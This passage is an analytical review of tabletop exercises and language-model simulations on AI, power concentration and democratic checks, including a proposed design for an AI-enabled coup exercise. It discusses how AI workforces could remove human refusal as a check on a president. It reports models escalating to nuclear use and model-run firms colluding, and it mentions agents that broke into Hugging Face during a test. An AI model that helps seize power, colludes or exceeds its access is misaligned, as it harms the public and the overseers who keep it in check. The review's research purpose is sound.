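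To address slow decision-making, the report proposes authorising emergency spending before a crisis. A legislature might decide, for example, that extra unemployment benefits begin automatically once a certain share of office workers has lost their jobs within six months. This would give elected representatives time to debate the threshold and the size of the payments. The scheme would need much faster labour-market statistics, which RAND also recommends. It would be less dangerous than giving officials standing authority to shut down machines, because a government can stop a mistaken payment fairly easily and the payments don't take away anything critics need in order to object.

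Players repeatedly worried that the few companies in charge of transformative AI might escape oversight, gain a hold over politics and amass enough wealth to destabilise democracy. These are among the clearest warnings about power concentration in any of RAND's exercises. By contrast, the players in Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency, who all represented the government, mostly wanted to work more closely with such companies. The difference may be due to this exercise including business and civil society leaders, or to its crisis being about jobs rather than a foreign rival or an attack.

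RAND staff used an internal AI tool to combine the notes from the runs, then reviewed the findings for accuracy and completeness. This should work well for concerns that many groups shared, but it could more easily miss an objection that only one group raised. The recommendations are for policymakers and include plans for dealing with dominant AI companies, ranging from information-sharing to emergency intervention.

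*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on published research, interviews and five RAND tabletop exercises to explore what business and civil society could do on their own under existing laws and market conditions. AI developers, cloud providers and companies that use AI for high-risk purposes could set up separate risk teams, give staff a formal route for raising concerns and document why a system is safe. Smaller users could begin by naming an executive responsible for AI, listing where they use it and making sure a person can override important decisions. Big customers, investors and insurers could refuse to deal with developers that fail to meet safety criteria. Unions, employers, charities and community organisations could help workers change jobs, prepare their areas for shocks and give the public credible information about AI.

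Some of these measures give outsiders more influence than others over the most capable systems. A risk team inside a leading AI company answers to the company's managers. Retraining helps people live with decisions that others have made. Customers, investors and insurers can put real pressure on a developer that needs them, such as a company that sells AI services and has to raise billions for data centres. They would have less influence over a company that kept its best system for internal use, as the leading companies in AI 2027 do, and could pay for its own expansion. Large customers would therefore do better to demand safety terms early.

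### Animal campaigners in a race between superpowers

*AGI × Animals Wargame* is Sentient Futures' account of an exercise it ran in Warsaw in September 2025, in which 19 leaders of the animal movement tested whether their strategies would survive rapid AI progress and international tension. Sentient Futures, which works on the welfare of all sentient beings, adapted the exercise from one by the AI Futures Project. Its staff first ran the original unchanged to learn how it worked, then ran it with an animal-welfare scenario at another event, and revised it again for Warsaw.

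Players mostly worked in pairs and took roles that suited their expertise. They represented governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, campaigners, funders and the media. The game had four rounds and lasted three hours. The scenario began in January 2029, with J. D. Vance's administration in office in the United States. China was introducing "Golden Wing", an AI-run system for raising caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa.

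In the first round, the US government banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, by executive order. It also refused imports from Golden Wing, which led American meat companies to build similar systems. Huge campaigns against Golden Wing in several African regions had little effect on what people bought, because the chicken was cheap and available. An undercover investigation in China also failed.

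Campaigners had more success inside an AI company, where vegan employees went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike worked briefly. After the second round, the organisers announced that American companies had developed AGI. This made the employees replaceable, and the US government ordered the company to fire them.

Meat industry lobbyists meanwhile persuaded the US government that animal groups were harming the economy. Some groups and foundations lost their tax-exempt status or had it frozen, and major funders paused their support for animal-rights organisations. One frustrated donor tried to assassinate the president, and some of the media and public treated the donor as an anti-hero. The United States tightened controls on chip exports, China agreed a deal with the EU for chip components, and a pause in AI development soon collapsed. By the last round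 China was stockpiling food and a world war seemed close. Governments and the public cared more about food supplies than about animal welfare wherever war, unemployment or rising prices threatened.

Sentient Futures concludes that mass mobilisation struggled under political crackdowns, and that fear of unrest during a possible war overshadowed it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on its Societal Warfare games shows how a government might see such protests. In seven runs, players acting as US policymakers faced a Chinese influence campaign that exploited Americans' grievances about AI safety and lost jobs, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to distinguish protest from foreign influence, cyber intrusion and physical attack in time to respond. The scenario's designers made the foreign campaign real, and nobody represented protesters unconnected to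 it. Real officials who suspected foreign involvement could restrict a movement that no foreign power had helped.

The campaigns in Africa failed because consumers preferred affordable chicken, not because anyone suppressed them. The campaigners lost influence, but consumers still shaped the outcome through what they bought. Even a government could meet resistance from consumers, as one did when it proposed that China shift from pork to chicken, which needs less feed, and found that people were culturally attached to pork. The players wondered whether campaigners should encourage that attachment, since chickens are much smaller than pigs and replacing pork with chicken means killing far more animals.

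### Tactics that still worked

Animal-welfare and animal-rights groups formed a coalition early in the game, which kept them going when funders withdrew and some groups lost their tax status. Campaigners also benefited from relationships that funders had built with sympathetic employees of AI companies. These employees became extremely rich and gave the movement hundreds of millions of dollars, some of it with almost no conditions, so they had influence as donors as well as workers. But the government could still damage the charities they funded.

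Alternative proteins did well almost everywhere except the United States. Several governments and private investors funded them, and AI sped up product development and manufacturing. Many countries came to see them as strategic infrastructure that would protect their food supply in a war. The campaigners got part of what they wanted because governments wanted it for other reasons.

The EU had a more direct success when it blocked Golden Wing chicken under its regulations and China offered a cage-free version to get into the market. The EU controlled access to a market that a leading AI power wanted, and it could keep refusing until the offer improved. Campaigners tried a similar approach when they began working with meat companies on welfare measurements for AI-run farms, but no law or retailer required anyone to meet the standards. The work slowed as campaigners returned to opposing the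 industry.

Sentient Futures concludes from these events that campaigners should build relationships with AI companies, prepare for sudden donations, plan to mobilise workers who lose their jobs to AGI, and connect their cause to food security. It also warns that making enemies of powerful actors could endanger the whole movement. This advice may help the movement survive, but a movement that depends on AI companies for money and legitimacy will find it harder to oppose them.

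### Weak positions and weak moves

The organisers scripted some of the players' weakness in these exercises. They chose when AGI would arrive in the animal game and when the European ministers would lose their leverage. The collapse of the strike illustrates Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people lose influence when nobody needs their labour, but it doesn't test the argument, because the announcement of AGI made the workers replaceable by definition.

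Sentient Futures reports that every run ended in escalation between the United States and China, but this drift towards war is also weaker evidence than it appears, because all the runs were based on the AI Futures exercise, which is about an AI race. The organisers say that next time they would make players direct more of their actions at animals and fewer at the race. Campaigners might also have had more room to act if governments in the game had spent less time on chips.

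The game favoured roles that could act quickly. A president can issue an order in a single round, while a campaign has to recruit people, win over the public and change policy. One player felt that the movement's normal strategies had no time to work. This difference in speed also exists outside the game, but four rounds probably exaggerated it. Sentient Futures also found that governments reversed earlier regulations and welfare commitments easily, with little accountability. Its list of roles includes no court or legislature that could have suspended the ban on cultivated meat or restored a charity's tax status.

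The campaigners could have played better, too. One participant called the animal organisations "woefully underprepared" and doubted that anyone had worked out a strategy beforehand. People from the same movement also played the campaigners' opponents, which may have made those opponents less realistic, since a movement leader has only an outsider's idea of what a hostile president or a meat company wants. Sentient Futures accepts that the game was only as good as its players' understanding of their characters.

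Even so, the organisers point out that some of the game's more extreme events had real parallels. An executive order had threatened charities' tax status earlier in 2025, and the political activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated the day after the game. The threat to tax status is the more useful parallel, because the government used the same power in the game. The killing shows that political violence was possible but is little guide to how an animal-welfare donor would behave.

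The animal game also provides little evidence about whether mass protest could stop a president who exceeded his powers. Protesters against a president can ask officials and soldiers to disobey him, while campaigners against caged chickens need millions of shoppers to pay more for food.

The EU's success is the best evidence that lacking the leading AI does not by itself make outsiders weak. In the same game and under the same pressure, the EU won a concession from China while the campaigners in Africa won nothing. The EU could close its market, whereas the campaigners could only ask others not to buy. That difference in leverage exists in the real world, and the rules reflected it reasonably well. The treatment of American charities is harder to interpret because no one could appeal against it. A second run with a player for the courts, a prepared campaign team and AGI arriving one round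 later would show whether the charities lost because the government was too strong or because the game gave them no way to appeal.

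## Exercises on the seizure of power in a democracy

No organisation appears to have published a report of an exercise on an AI-enabled coup. Someone may have run one and kept it private, because a detailed account of how players captured a government could also help people who wanted to do it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends that a US-led AGI project plan for an "internal coup", in which some of the people overseeing the AI try to take power, in about as much detail as the plan the United States kept for nuclear war between 1961 and 2003. Such a plan would not be an exercise, and the project's own staff would write it, so the plotters might well have read it. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, offered typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year in twelve priority areas, none of which concerns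 games.

*No Man's Land*, a game by the venture capital firm Lux Capital, is closer to the subject of AI-enabled power concentration. A group of officers, politicians and executives first played it in February 2024. In the game, a comedian wins the US presidency by promising to replace every federal employee with AI within four years. The eight players take the roles of five AI company heads, a budget director, a defence official and a congressional liaison. Replacing federal employees would remove people who might disobey a president, but the players deal with procurement, jobs and national security. The president doesn't want to rule forever and has promised to abolish his own job last.

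Other recent exercises on AI and democracy deal with foreign interference, like RAND's Societal Warfare games, or with false information, like the Centre for the Study of Democratic Institutions' *Stress-Testing AI Threats to Elections* (Vancouver, September 2025). The closest evidence about a seizure of power therefore comes from exercises in which AI plays little part. The most useful are five that the Brennan Center for Justice, a think tank at New York University's law school, organised in May and June 2024 about an authoritarian candidate winning the US presidency. AI appeared in them mainly as a source of deepfake videos. A forum post, *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, presents them as a model for preparing for AGI.

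### How the Brennan Center set up its games

Two of the organisers, the law professor and former Defense Department official Rosa Brooks and the historian Nils Gilman, had earlier helped to found the Transition Integrity Project. In June 2020 the project gathered more than 100 current and former officials, campaign leaders and other experts for four exercises on a contested election. Its *Preventing a Disrupted Presidential Election and Transition* (2020) judged that Donald Trump would probably contest the result by both legal and extra-legal means. Brooks said in a press report, *A bipartisan group secretly gathered to game out a contested Trump-Biden election*, that every scenario ended in street violence and political impasse, but Gilman said in Democracy Now!'s *What If Trump Refuses to Accept a Biden Victory?* that every scenario did except the one in which Biden won by a landslide.

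The 2020 games were about whether a president would give up office. In 2024 Brooks, Gilman and the journalist Barton Gellman started with a president who had won and taken office lawfully, and tested how well checks and balances could restrain him.

According to the Brennan Center's *The Democracy Futures Project*, the 175 participants were Republicans, Democrats and independents, and some had served in Trump's first administration. They included retired generals, union and faith leaders, activists, business executives, and former governors, cabinet members and members of Congress. Brooks writes in The New Republic's *I Helped Run “War Games” on Trump’s Plans. They Were Not Reassuring* that the organisers matched roles to experience, so retired four-star generals played four-star generals.

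Each game had about 35 players in three teams. Red was the president's side, Blue opposed him, and the Nonaligned team included judges, career civil servants and business leaders. Players announced their moves and countermoves to everyone, and Ed McGrady, an experienced game designer, controlled the play. One game began with a Republican Congress and the others with a closely divided one. In two games players could act in any area. The other three focused on immigration, the use of the military at home, and the president's regulatory, investigative and prosecutorial powers. The organisers left out ordinary policy disputes such as taxes, and told Red to use only actions that Trump had publicly supported.

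### A president calls out the troops

Gellman's account for the Brennan Center describes one game almost move by move. The game opens on Inauguration Day 2025 with protesters filling city centres. The president invokes the Insurrection Act, which lets him use military forces inside the country. He orders the National Guard, part-time soldiers normally under governors' command, into federal service in all 50 states.

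The formal checks failed first. Blue sued, but the judge dismissed the case because courts have read the act as leaving the decision to the president alone. When the House of Representatives moved to cut off money for the deployment, the attorney general found a way to pay for it from existing budgets.

Governors had more effect. A Blue governor deployed her Guard under her own authority and urged its commander to disobey the president. Unexpectedly, a Red governor objected too. He wanted his soldiers available for emergencies in his own state, and many of them had civilian jobs as police officers, firefighters and paramedics.

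Then the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, asked the president to define the mission. He also asked when soldiers could use force against Americans exercising their constitutional rights, and said a military lawyer would have to review the rules. The president fired him. A second general warned that the call-up would use about half the forces reserved for emergencies abroad, then tried to turn the president's demands into an order soldiers could carry out, but the president fired him too.

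The resistance eventually persuaded the president to drop the full national call-up. The defence secretary drafted orders that were not illegal on their face, and the generals obeyed them. Soldiers still went into the cities, though military leaders had headed off talk of potentially lethal measures. Organisers kept the protests peaceful, and clergy stood between the two sides. McGrady then rolled two 20-sided dice, and the result largely spared the players bloodshed. Gellman admits that the game could have ended differently with another roll.

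According to Gellman, nobody disregarded an order from the president. The officers influenced him through questions and legal reviews, which delayed the president and gave him practical reasons to accept less than he wanted.

### Lawsuits, protests and a divided opposition

In two of the five games, Red overwhelmed Blue by acting on many fronts at once. One Red administration fired inspectors general, senior officials and several generals, opened criminal investigations into political opponents, threatened the tax status of universities and think tanks, and refused to spend money that Congress had appropriated. Career prosecutors who resisted bringing baseless charges resigned or lost their jobs, and the attorney general found replacements who would bring them.

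In the game on mass deportation, Blue put most of its effort into lawsuits that moved too slowly. Federal, state and city officials also could not answer questions such as whether a city's police could stop federal marshals from rounding up people without papers. Red struggled too. In The Bulwark's *Democracy Will Suffer a Relatively Quiet Death. We Simulated It*, Brooks reports that one attempt to detain millions of migrants failed for lack of money and infrastructure, and that government employees in several games slowed the president by repeatedly asking about budgets, logistics and legal authority. But many civil servants and business leaders stayed quiet to protect their jobs or profits.

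The courts let most of the president's actions proceed, and he sometimes ignored rulings that blocked the others. The players had no effective response. The opposition also lacked a leader, and its members distrusted one another.

Brooks and Gellman draw different lessons about protest. Brooks says large protests consistently backfired, because Red used deepfakes and agents provocateurs to help portray them as riots, then used them to justify crackdowns. Gellman thinks persistent, large-scale protest may be democracy's last defence. The games can't resolve this disagreement, because participants played activists, the media and civil society groups, but apparently nobody played ordinary voters, whose reaction would determine whether a protest had backfired.

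Brooks came away less worried about soldiers in the streets than about audits, investigations and dismissals that most people would never notice. If power were seized that way, the public would keep its formal right to object but use it less and less.

### The charge of partisanship

A few months before an election, the organisers assumed an authoritarian president and based his programme on one candidate's statements. This invited the objection that liberals were acting out their fears about an opponent. InfluenceWatch, a site that profiles advocacy groups, writes of "alleged autocratic threats". Some participants made the objection easier to believe. One writes in The New Republic's *Here’s How President Trump Would Run Roughshod Over Our Democracy* that the core conclusion was to get out the vote for Kamala Harris. Galen, in *America's Dark Future*, says he had to play one of Trump's "ideological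 freaks". The Democracy Funders Network's *Preparing for Authoritarianism* (2024), an invitation to donors, presents the exercises as help for "pro-democracy allies".

Gellman replies that the Brennan Center takes no position on how people should vote, that some of his colleagues were planning for a Democratic victory, and that everyone who played the president was a Republican or former Republican. Brooks adds that former Trump officials and other Republicans in the games repeatedly raised the bleak future she describes. The Republicans' participation and comments are good evidence against the claim that only liberals held these fears. They are weaker evidence of how the president's side would behave, because Republicans who accept such an invitation may be unusually critical of Trump.

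The doubt matters less when the question is what could restrain a president who did behave this way. A game that assumes an abusive president can still provide some insight into whether a governor can keep the Guard at home, but not into how likely such a president is.

Conservatives have used the same method. The Claremont Institute's *79 Days Report* (2020) simulated an undecided election that the parties contested in court until Congress met on January 6. In June 2024, Mike Howell of the Heritage Foundation and two colleagues ran exercises on threats to that year's election, reusing the name of the 2020 Transition Integrity Project. *Democracy on the Front Lines* (2024), from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, covers exercises on a contested count in one county and on unrest on Inauguration Day.

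### Which checks needed people who could refuse

Forethought's argument about AI-enabled coups depends on how much the cooperation of soldiers and officials matters. The Brennan games are useful for studying this because players could withhold their cooperation. The table lists what limited the president in those games. The last column is an inference, since no player faced an AI workforce.

| What limited the president | Did it depend on people refusing or stalling? | What AI might change |
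|---|---|---|
| Generals asked about the mission and the rules of force | Yes | Automated planning and weapons could remove most of this check |
| Civil servants asked about budgets, logistics and authority | Yes | AI staff could remove most of it |
| Governors of both parties resisted the Guard call-up | Partly | Governors would keep their offices, but the president might not need their soldiers |
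| Mass detention cost too much and lacked infrastructure | No | AI could save labour, though sites and money would remain scarce |
| Protesters stayed peaceful and soldiers did little harm | Partly, and luck helped | Machines might not hesitate as soldiers do |

Participants in the games also judged that no president could find enough people who were both loyal and experienced to fill the thousands of posts that such plans require. Of the limits on such plans, AI would weaken this one most directly. When prosecutors resisted, the attorney general had to find lawyers willing to replace them, and each new appointee might also resist. With capable and obedient AI prosecutors, he would need only one system, which he could copy.

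Some of the most effective objections were about a shortage of people, not conscience. The Red governor needed his police officers and firefighters, and the second general worried about running out of troops. A president with a large robotic force could answer these objections without replacing anyone who might object on principle, so even a partly automated army could weaken this restraint.

If the inference is right, AI would weaken the checks that worked best in the games and leave in place several that worked badly or were not tested. Courts, elections, legislatures and state governments would still exist. So would competing companies and foreign governments, at least until one company or government gained a decisive lead. But courts and Congress restrained the president least in the Brennan games, and none of the published accounts describes a later election that could have removed him.

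The surviving institutions also need people to carry out their decisions. A judge's order takes effect because officials obey it, and an AI workforce that put the president first would ignore it, as Red ignored the courts. Elections need officials to count the votes and the loser's staff to leave. 80,000 Hours warns that very fast AI progress could also make election cycles too slow to have much influence. States look sturdier because they have their own laws, police and taxes, but the federal government would depend on them less.

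Secrecy could make matters worse. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that an AI-enabled coup could be quick and hidden because governments know little about the systems companies use internally. The Brennan players heard one another's moves, but in a hidden coup, a general who never received the order couldn't question it or warn a governor.

This inference calls for caution, first because human refusal is already an unreliable protection. After a 2020 simulation of foreign interference in an election, participants told the Alliance for Securing Democracy (2020) that the response depended too much on the personal integrity of decision-makers in Washington and Silicon Valley. Second, AI systems might refuse too, if their developers train them to follow the law. Longview asks what such a system should do with an order that looks valid but that a court would probably find unlawful. The generals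 in the Insurrection Act game obeyed orders that were not illegal on their face. A law-following system might have done the same, or it might have asked the chairman's questions in every unit at once. A president could not silence such a system by firing one officer, but he might be able to retrain it.

### What an AI-coup exercise could test

A researcher could start from the Insurrection Act scenario, because people have already played it without AI. The researcher would mainly vary the share of federal staff and military planners that AI had replaced, for instance none, a third and nearly all. In the runs with AI, half the groups would have systems that obeyed the president when the president and the courts disagreed, and half would have systems that obeyed the courts. This difference doesn't apply without AI, so there would be five versions of the game. Later runs could vary whether Congress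 and judges can read the records of what officials ask the AI to do.

The control team would have to decide in advance how competent the AI is and which orders it can misunderstand. If the AI did whatever the president wanted, more AI would produce more obedience by definition. A player could play the AI workforce, following written instructions that sometimes conflict, as real ones would, and deciding when to ask for clarification. Moves should be secret unless someone in the game has a way to discover them.

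For each presidential order, observers would record whether it took effect, how much other players narrowed it, how long it took and how many people had to cooperate. They would also note when anyone outside the executive branch first learned of it and whether any player could still reverse it when play stopped. In the debrief, players who complied with an order could explain whether they agreed with it, feared dismissal or never realised they had a choice.

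Running each version ten times would take 50 runs and, at the Brennan Center's scale, 1,750 participants, ten times as many as its whole project. A cast of eight, as in *No Man's Land*, would reduce that to 400, but it would need to include a judge, a governor, a general and a legislator. The president could be a fictional Republican in half the runs and a fictional Democrat in the other half, with the same powers in both and members of both parties on each side. The inference would gain some support if orders went through faster and with fewer changes as the AI workforce grew, whichever party held office. It would lose support if governors and courts made up for the missing officials, or if the law-following AI blocked more unlawful orders than the human staff had.

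## Simulations in which language models are the players

Language models could play all fifty runs of the proposed coup exercise without human participants. Researchers have already had models act out a struggle for control of an AI company, a race to AGI and a series of nuclear crises. These simulations produce far more data than human games can, but much of it may show how the models behave rather than how people would.

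### How a model takes a turn

A program sends the model a written prompt that sets out its role, what has happened so far and which actions it can take. The model replies with a move and usually the reasons for it. When all the players have replied, a set of formulas or another language model works out the results. The program adds these to the history and sends the next prompts. After the last turn, the researcher can run the game again from the same starting position or with one detail changed, such as whether a court can block the president's orders.

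A researcher can put the same model in the same position a hundred times, which is more control than human games usually allow. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) points out that human players differ in background and in how they feel on the day, and that adjudicators vary too. Even a well-funded project could not pay for enough human games to account for all these differences.

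When language models replace human players, the main loss is the knowledge people bring to the game. Panda and Reddie mention institutional knowledge, attitudes to risk formed over a career, and professional beliefs that may never come up in an interview. A retired general, for example, knows which orders his colleagues would have questioned, and much of that was never written down for a model to learn from.

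Debriefs are also less reliable, because a model asked why it made a move may give a plausible story that had nothing to do with the choice. Some designers make the model write its reasons before it moves. This rules out explanations invented afterwards, but it doesn't prove that the stated reasons produced the move.

### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned five days later. Fable Studio re-created the crisis in *Wargames*, with language models playing the leading figures in a virtual San Francisco. They included Altman, his colleagues Mira Murati and Greg Brockman, the board member Helen Toner, and Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic. Each character had a personality and some private information, and all aimed to control OpenAI or be in the best possible position when the five days ended.

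On its turn, a player reviewed the situation, drew up several options and chose one, such as calling someone, meeting them or building an alliance. Fable could also announce news to everyone or leak it to a single player. After each round, another language model, the adjudicator, read the complete log and named a winner, and at the end it named an overall winner.

Altman returned in four of Fable's 20 runs of the simulation. Players mostly gathered information and avoided direct confrontation, though many formed alliances around the third day. Murati's character changed strategy 3.1 times a day on average, compared with 1.8 for the others. Brockman's character dealt with 78% of the core players. Fable concludes that informal networks mattered more than formal authority.

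That would be an important finding about who controls a leading AI company, but the game's design may have produced it. A game of calls, meetings and alliances favours whoever has the most contacts. The adjudicator also had no fixed test for control of OpenAI. In one run it gave overall victory to Amodei because he was recruiting OpenAI's staff while the others fought over the top job. This is a reasonable view of power in the AI industry, but another adjudicator might have chosen whoever was chief executive.

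Fable treats the four returns in 20 runs as a sign that Altman's real return was unlikely. The low number could equally mean that the simulation left out whatever brought him back. The most visible pressure on the board came from OpenAI's employees, most of whom threatened to resign unless it reinstated him, but Fable's cast included only leading figures. The models' training data may also have included accounts of the crisis, in which case they already had information about how it ended. Fable's account is also careless in places, dating the events once to November 2024 and once to September 2023.

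### Four companies race to AGI

In an open-source simulation from 2026, each of four models plays the company that built it. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind, and DeepSeek's model plays DeepSeek. The companies compete for compute, capital and influence. Each turn represents a year, and each company takes up to two of seven possible actions, which include buying compute, lobbying its government and damaging a competitor's reputation. Players can exchange short messages but choose their actions without seeing the others' choices.

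The adjudicators are panels of three models, one each from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. They check that proposed actions follow the rules, score the state of the world and each company's conduct, and adjust the values of the American and Chinese governments, which have no players.

The developers ran dozens of games of three turns each. Companies focused on accumulating resources when the scenario included partial nationalisation of American compute and state oversight of Chinese laboratories. A breakthrough in AI alignment made the companies more transparent. Games in which the players sent messages ended with higher scores for general prosperity. Claude improved most on its starting position, but no company achieved a "dominant win", which requires a final score at least twice the runner-up's.

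The absence of dominant wins is weak evidence about power concentration, because a company's score combines its resources with its conduct. The developers accept that a dominant win could mean either exceptionally good behaviour or a dangerous accumulation of power. The weight given to each part also affected how the models played. They bought compute and invested when resources counted for more, and showed restraint when conduct did.

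Other rules make it hard for anyone to dominate. The simulation caps the compute that each country can devote to AI, and if companies ask for more than is left, they share it. Each game covers only three years, so a lead has little time to grow. Players always tell the truth about their actions, and they cannot hide a system, take over a rival or defy a government. The simulation therefore leaves out most of the routes to extreme power that Forethought describes. Claude, GPT and Gemini also helped score games they were playing in, so Claude's success needs checking by outside judges.

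The developers call their results preliminary and want to add deception and run games of 10 to 50 turns. Even then, a model playing the company that built it has no access to the executives' private plans, so it can only act out their public image.

### Rich and poor, strong and weak

Other researchers have studied simpler contests for economic or political power. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes experiments in which model-run firms with competing profit goals began to collude and divide markets. Curbing the collusion required strict enforcement by an institution. Many of these markets had only two firms and a fixed way of interacting, so no other firm could enter and undercut them.

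*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives four model players unequal power over a shared resource by letting some act earlier or take more than others. Over twelve rounds, cooperation was fragile when the players were unequal. But the weaker players couldn't talk to one another, punish anyone or form a coalition, which is how people with little formal power usually resist. By contrast, *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) lets models elect their leaders.

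Resistance is also possible in *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026). In one version, a single player starts as the governing centre of a group of 30, and members can leave if it exploits them. This is close to how a game should test human agency, because the designers can see whether being able to leave gives the governed any power over their ruler. However, leaving a real state is much harder, and would be harder still if one state dominated the world.

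The largest of these studies, Regmi's *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026), shows how easily a simulation can appear to produce entrenched power. It put 100 model players in charge of a town economy based on part of Pokhara, Nepal, where they earned wages, ran businesses and set prices for up to 26 simulated weeks. Over 91 runs, money almost stopped moving. When Regmi gave 20 of the players 5,000 rupees each, they still held 96.7% of it long afterwards. The distribution of wealth hardly changed over two simulated weeks.

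These models seldom spent money, whereas people with rent to pay and children to feed would have done so. That explains the distribution more simply than the rich having locked in their position. Swapping the underlying model changed every outcome that Regmi measured, so the finding about inequality depends on which company's model plays the townspeople and is not yet evidence about real towns.

### Nuclear war in 20 games out of 21

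Crisis simulations provide more evidence on whether models can stand in for people, because researchers have long run similar games with human players. In the best-known recent example, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

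Each turn, the model first assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced an intention in public and chose an action in private, and the two did not have to match. It chose from 30 options described in words, from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's cities. A program compared the two sides' actions and gave territory to whichever had escalated further, in proportion to the gap. A lead of five points won the game. A nuclear-level move also had a small chance of accidentally turning into a more extreme one.

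At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, which ran for 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. Threats of strategic nuclear attack occurred in 76% of games. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini ever chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser strike or threat. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

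News coverage has been unclear about what the main figure, 95%, measures. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives it as the share of games with nuclear threats. In Payne's paper, at least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and at least one used a nuclear weapon in 95% of games.

In scenarios without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost to every other model it faced. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time. Payne cautions that the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so time pressure alone may not explain the change. Still, a researcher who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have judged it safely cautious.

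### Training text or the aim of the game

League and Dawson expected the same readiness to escalate when they put models in charge of two nuclear states, Red and Blue, that had an old border dispute. At first the models set their own aims, and they staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The models used nuclear weapons only when Red received an explicit objective to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

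League and Dawson therefore suggest that models escalate because of the objectives a game gives them. Panda and Reddie had earlier suggested that models escalate because they have learned from writing about nuclear strategy, which is full of threats and resolve and has much less on how to back down or accept defeat. States also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so models can't learn from them.

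Much in Payne's design supports the explanation that models escalate because of the objectives they are given. The rules rewarded the side that escalated further, and one side was always the aggressor. Threats against cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one. In one scenario, the instructions said that survival required decisive nuclear action. A model that followed these rules and instructions would look warlike regardless of its training data.

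But the models behaved differently under the same rules, so objectives cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-5.2 often held back when escalation would have helped it win. Payne suspects this restraint comes from training in which people rate a model's answers and tend to reward harmless ones, though he cannot confirm this from outside OpenAI.

League and Dawson can't settle the question either. They ran each of their three cases only a few times, and their players wrote moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They say they don't know whether the free-form moves or the lack of an objective kept the games peaceful. The two explanations may also work together, since an instruction to win could lead a model to draw on the most coercive parts of its training data.

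A better test would run the same models through the same crisis many times in each condition, with and without an objective and with and without a menu. Training text is harder to vary, but researchers could give some players a set of texts on how to end wars short of victory and see whether their moves change.

Fable told every character in its simulation to control OpenAI or finish in the best possible position. If models mostly pursue the aims in their prompts, a simulation like this can show how a power struggle might unfold, but not whether the people involved would have started one. Scoring influences human players too, but one of the American players in Intelligence Rising sought cooperation even though the rules didn't reward it.

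### A Russia without bottlenecks

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game that George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries played against ChatGPT 4.0, which took the role of Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under naval escort. For each move, ChatGPT had to weigh Russia's priorities, the influence of institutions such as the defence ministry, and a penalty for risky escalation before producing a single national decision.

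The attachés found ChatGPT a credible opponent in several respects. When Norway tried to board the platform, it sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN, stopped Arctic oil exports and staged footage that showed the boarding as aggression. This divided the allies who wanted to press on from those who feared losing the public argument. Participants recognised the mixture of legal claims, deniable operations and military pressure from real Russian behaviour.

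They and four outside specialists on Russia also found it too reasonable. It never made a nuclear threat, never reacted out of humiliation and never used a personal call between leaders to apply pressure. Its operations ran without the supply problems, corruption and distorted reports that hamper real Russian forces. It also made factual mistakes. It offered Poland good terms on liquefied natural gas that Russia doesn't sell there, and justified a "safety zone" with a treaty that doesn't provide for one, as the Latvian attaché noticed.

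Wolfe attributes much of this to the prompt. The penalty encouraged caution, and the instructions described Russia as a set of institutions without saying how Vladimir Putin makes decisions. Wolfe also thinks that models default to moderate, rational answers because they learn from a broad range of text, which would explain why this one escalated too little. Panda and Reddie use training text to explain why models escalate too much. Both may be right about different models and prompts, but since training text has been used to explain opposite results, it can't yet be used to predict what a model will do in a new game.

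The game had no human team playing Russia for comparison, so the experts could judge only whether ChatGPT's behaviour seemed plausible. Their complaint about the smoothly running state still matters for simulating a coup. When a model plays an entire government as a single decision-maker, the game leaves out the generals and civil servants who slowed the president in the Brennan Center's exercises. This could make a seizure of power look much easier than it would be, even in a scenario with no AI workforce.

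### Which jobs suit a model

Panda and Reddie think that calling these simulations wargames is a category error, because a wargame studies how people reason under uncertainty and pressure, while a contest between models produces data about models. Payne partly agrees, since he presents his results as "machine psychology", but he hopes that models could become a tool for exploring human crises once researchers have worked out where model and human reasoning differ. However, he cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models playing a US-China crisis were significantly more aggressive than human security experts.

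Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that models will ever replace people in matrix games, where players argue for what their actions should achieve. Cohen argues that people have grudges and favourites and think about the survival of the people and states they represent, whereas a model works towards a set goal. People also forget things, and even the best-informed expert knows less than a model has read. Cohen adds that models may not keep secrets or respect the limits of a game, and points to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test.

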